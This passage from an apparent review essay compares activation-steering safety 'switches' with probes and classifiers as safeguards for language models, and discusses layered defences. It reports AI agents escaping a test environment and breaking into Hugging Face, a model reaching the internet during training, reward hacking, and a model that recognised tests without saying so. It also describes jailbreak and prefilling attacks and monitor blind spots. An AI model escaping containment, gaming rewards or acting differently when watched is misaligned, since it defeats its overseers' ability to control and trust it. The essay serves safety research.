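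Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some SAE features give good control over the topics they represent. However, the researchers could discard any topic for which they found no good feature. A developer who wants to stop a model from helping with poisons has to use whatever poison features the SAE has.

Trained steering methods have come closer to matching prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced RePS in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). RePS learns from preferences between replies to promote or suppress a concept. They report that it substantially narrowed the gap with prompting in Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes steering that imitates a prompt's effect on the model's activations, and reports better scores than prompting on one AxBench layer in each Gemma 2 model. Scores improved because the replies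 included the concept more successfully, but the smaller model's replies also became noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a lighter trained method called a shift adapter on Gemma-2-2B. Across 500 concepts, LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter scored 0.867. These scores come from shorter replies and different instructions, so only the difference between the two methods is informative.

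The prompting result seems solid. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 for its own steering prompts on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as in AxBench. AxBench's choice of concepts and instructions is more open to criticism. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that concepts taken from SAE features are often very narrow, and that the benchmark's instructions are sampled rather than designed to test each concept.

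Steering can now match or beat prompting on some parts of AxBench, but the methods that do so learn from examples of the desired output. The evidence for clamping a feature chosen by its label is much weaker.

### Adding a concept and preventing harm

AxBench measures whether a method can add a concept to a reply, whereas a safety switch has to keep harmful content out. A good refusal switch could fail the benchmark because a fluent refusal of a harmful request might score 2 for containing a refusal, 2 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, which gives an overall score of 0.

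The two tasks also differ in how much failure is acceptable. A method that added the right concept to 90% of replies would do very well on AxBench, but a switch that stopped 90% of harmful replies would still be weak against an attacker who can keep trying.

Suppression may also be harder because the method has to work against what the model would normally do. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes steering models towards six levels of thinking used in education, from remembering facts to creating something new. Every method scored poorly on "remember", where the model had to stop elaborating. The best score was below 0.51, compared with 1.40 for "evaluate". This is one example, and it concerns style rather than harm.

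Steering has an advantage over prompting when users are hostile. Safety instructions and attacks are both text, so an attack can contradict an instruction or tell the model to ignore it. A steering vector changes the model's activations whatever the prompt contains. When the task was to suppress a concept, steering with RePS resisted prompt-based jailbreaks that defeated prompting. Those tests used general concepts, so the two methods still need to be compared on harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a system prompt on Phi-3 Mini, but their two measurements of its success against multi-turn attacks disagreed too widely to settle the question.

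### What happens when a safeguard makes a mistake?

A switch changes every reply it acts on, so each mistake affects a user directly. A classifier or probe only produces a score, and the developer can set the software to block the reply, record the exchange for later review, or send it for a more careful check.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system whose first stage uses little compute to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges because a flag doesn't lead directly to a refusal. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, the system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and refuses about 0.05%.

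The table applies these rates to 100,000 exchanges and shows what would happen if the same first stage triggered something else.

| Response to a flag | Result for the 5,500 flagged exchanges |
|---|---|
| Record | Users get the normal replies, and staff can review them later |
| Escalate | The second classifier checks them all, and about 50 end in refusal |
| Block | All 5,500 users get a refusal |
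| Steer | The switch changes all 5,500 replies |

Unlike a refusal, a switch's mistake can also be hard to notice, because the steered reply may only be vaguer or less complete than it would have been. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, reports that steering degrades replies mainly by making them hedge, and that MMLU doesn't capture this damage. A developer would have to compare replies with the switch on and off to see it.

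Classifiers and probes also have weaknesses. Some probes that score text as it arrives react to isolated technical terms, so they can flag harmless discussions among chemists or biologists. They can also miss attacks, as in the adaptive test where a probe blocked none of 300 attack prompts. Recording and reviewing an exchange takes time, so a user may have read a harmful answer before anyone looks at it, whereas a switch acts while the model is writing.

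### Probes in use

The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation, because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, estimates that checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the system. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which serious harm was possible. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation.

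In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested a similar idea, using linear probes and partly retrained models to detect instructions for biological weapons. The tests included instructions disguised in unfamiliar ways and adversarial attacks. Booth reports that Anthropic now uses probes to flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the two-stage design, together with updated models and other optimisations, was about as robust as a single classifier that checks every exchange, but used 5.4 times less computation. Combining probes with external classifiers improved performance further. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the finished system used 40 times less computation in total and had a refusal rate of 0.05%, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. These are Anthropic's own measurements. The refusal rate covers all traffic, nearly all of it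 presumably harmless, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

Google DeepMind used its findings to deploy probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. The researchers focused on cyberattacks, where harmful requests can be hard to tell from harmless ones. They found that probes needed both a suitable design and varied training data to work on new kinds of input. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy with little compute.

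OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own agents during training and testing. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes are the first layer of monitoring. Other models then review the agents' reasoning and actions, and the system alerts a person if they may need to intervene.

OpenAI tested this system on recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after this incident, so the replay isn't an independent test. A case from September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing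 the alert three minutes later. That was fast enough to investigate while the training run continued, but would be too slow to stop a chatbot's reply.

Goodfire has also built probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. The company reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating and can reveal it in real time.

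Most of these safeguards don't need an SAE. *Rogue AI Agents Is Surface Level Monitoring Enough* describes probes that predict whether an agent is about to take a risky action with a tool. Probes on the residual stream were more accurate than probes on SAE features, which agrees with AxBench and earlier results from Smith and colleagues.

### Where developers use steering

Goodfire demonstrated a feature-level safety switch in Ember, a service that let customers steer features in Llama 3.3 70B. The switch strengthened a refusal feature whenever the system detected a jailbreak pattern. Goodfire claimed that this drastically increased robustness without affecting performance, speed or cost. That claim needs independent testing, because every trigger makes some mistakes and each mistake changes a reply.

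Goodfire used measures other than switches to keep Ember itself safe. Its *Our Approach to Safety* lists removing harmful features from the service, filtering inputs and outputs, and controlling access to the removed features. This was sensible because Ember's customers could change features themselves and might have been able to undo a switch.

Steering may be more useful as a research tool. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less suitable for products, but researchers can use it to test whether a feature causes what its label describes.

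The same method could test whether a model behaves better because it recognises a safety test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into ordinary language during Anthropic's pre-release audit. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its replies.

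Reading a model's activations can reveal whether it believes it is being tested, but not whether that belief changes its behaviour. To find out, a researcher could suppress the model's representation of being tested and repeat the test. If the rate of harmful replies rose from 2% to 8%, for example, the original result might have been too favourable. The researcher would also need to steer in random directions at the same strength, because Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering can weaken refusal too.

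A switch is useful in this kind of experiment if it causes a measurable change that the control does not, even if it isn't reliable enough for public use.

### The case for switches

The strongest argument for a switch is speed. If a new kind of misuse appears, an operator can turn on a prepared vector at once and turn it off again if it causes problems. Retraining takes longer, and the developer has to test and release a new version of the model. The vector takes very little compute to run, especially if the operator has computed it in advance.

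An operator can also use different strengths for different products without keeping several copies of the model. A homework assistant for children might use a high setting, while a tool for toxicologists might use a low one. But each setting needs its own tests, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a small increase in strength can greatly increase over-refusal or damage other abilities.

Light training shares some of these advantages. An operator can detach a LoRA adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. The training data can also be cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so the 144 examples for each concept cost less than one cent. Examples for a safety system would need more care, but a switch still saves less by avoiding light training than it would by avoiding retraining the whole model.

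A switch may also complement a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that adding steering to a prompt consistently improved instruction-following over the prompt alone, although some models became less coherent. These weren't safety tests, however.

Switches are most useful when the operator controls the running model. Someone who downloads an open model can remove a switch, just as Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models that had learned it in training.

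### Switches as one layer among several

Combining safeguards helps only if one catches what the other misses. For a switch and a probe,

P(both fail) = P(switch fails) × P(probe fails, given that the switch fails)

Suppose two safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. If their failures are independent, we would expect both to miss about 10 attacks, a combined failure rate of 1%. If both miss the same 100 attacks, the combined rate stays at 10% and the second safeguard stops no additional attacks.

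Two safeguards are likely to fail together if they use the same information. For example, a conditional switch and an alarm that share one probe will both miss any request that the probe misses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the study of blunt and indirect requests, describes a similar problem. A monitor that mainly catches requests the model would refuse anyway prevents little additional harm.

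Safeguards that examine different things are more likely to catch each other's failures. Yeo and colleagues found that disguised requests lowered Llama's refusal features much more than its harm features. A probe for harm might therefore still detect a disguised request that the model fails to refuse. A classifier that checks the finished reply doesn't depend on either set of features. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that the errors of Anthropic's probes and external classifiers overlap only partly, which helps explain why combining them works better.

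Mitra combined AlphaSteer with a probe that reads activations at the first tokens of the reply and halts the model if it detects a problem. AlphaSteer stopped attacks that worked through the meaning of the request, while the probe stopped prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Together they stopped 98.3% of attacks on Mistral and 99.4% on Llama, more than either did alone.

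With the probe in place, none of 40 prefilling attacks succeeded on any of seven models. The true failure rate for each model could still be about 7%, and Mitra limits the claim to one family of these attacks. The probe's false alarm rate fell from between 80% and 100% to near zero when its training sets changed.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In the earlier example, a probe scores harmless prompts 1 to 3 and harmful ones 6 to 8, and an alarm goes off above 4. If a switch at the same layer adds a vector of length 10 whose cosine similarity with the probe's direction is 0.3, every score rises by 3 and the alarm goes off for nearly all harmless prompts. If the similarity were −0.3, the scores of harmful prompts would fall to between 3 and 5, and the probe would miss many of them. A developer can avoid this by running the probe on the activations before the switch changes them,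 or by training the probe with the switch on.

Each layer also adds false refusals. If a switch wrongly refuses 4% of harmless requests and a classifier blocks another 1%, the system refuses 5% in total. The developer also has to test the complete system against adaptive attackers, who would look for requests that get past every layer.
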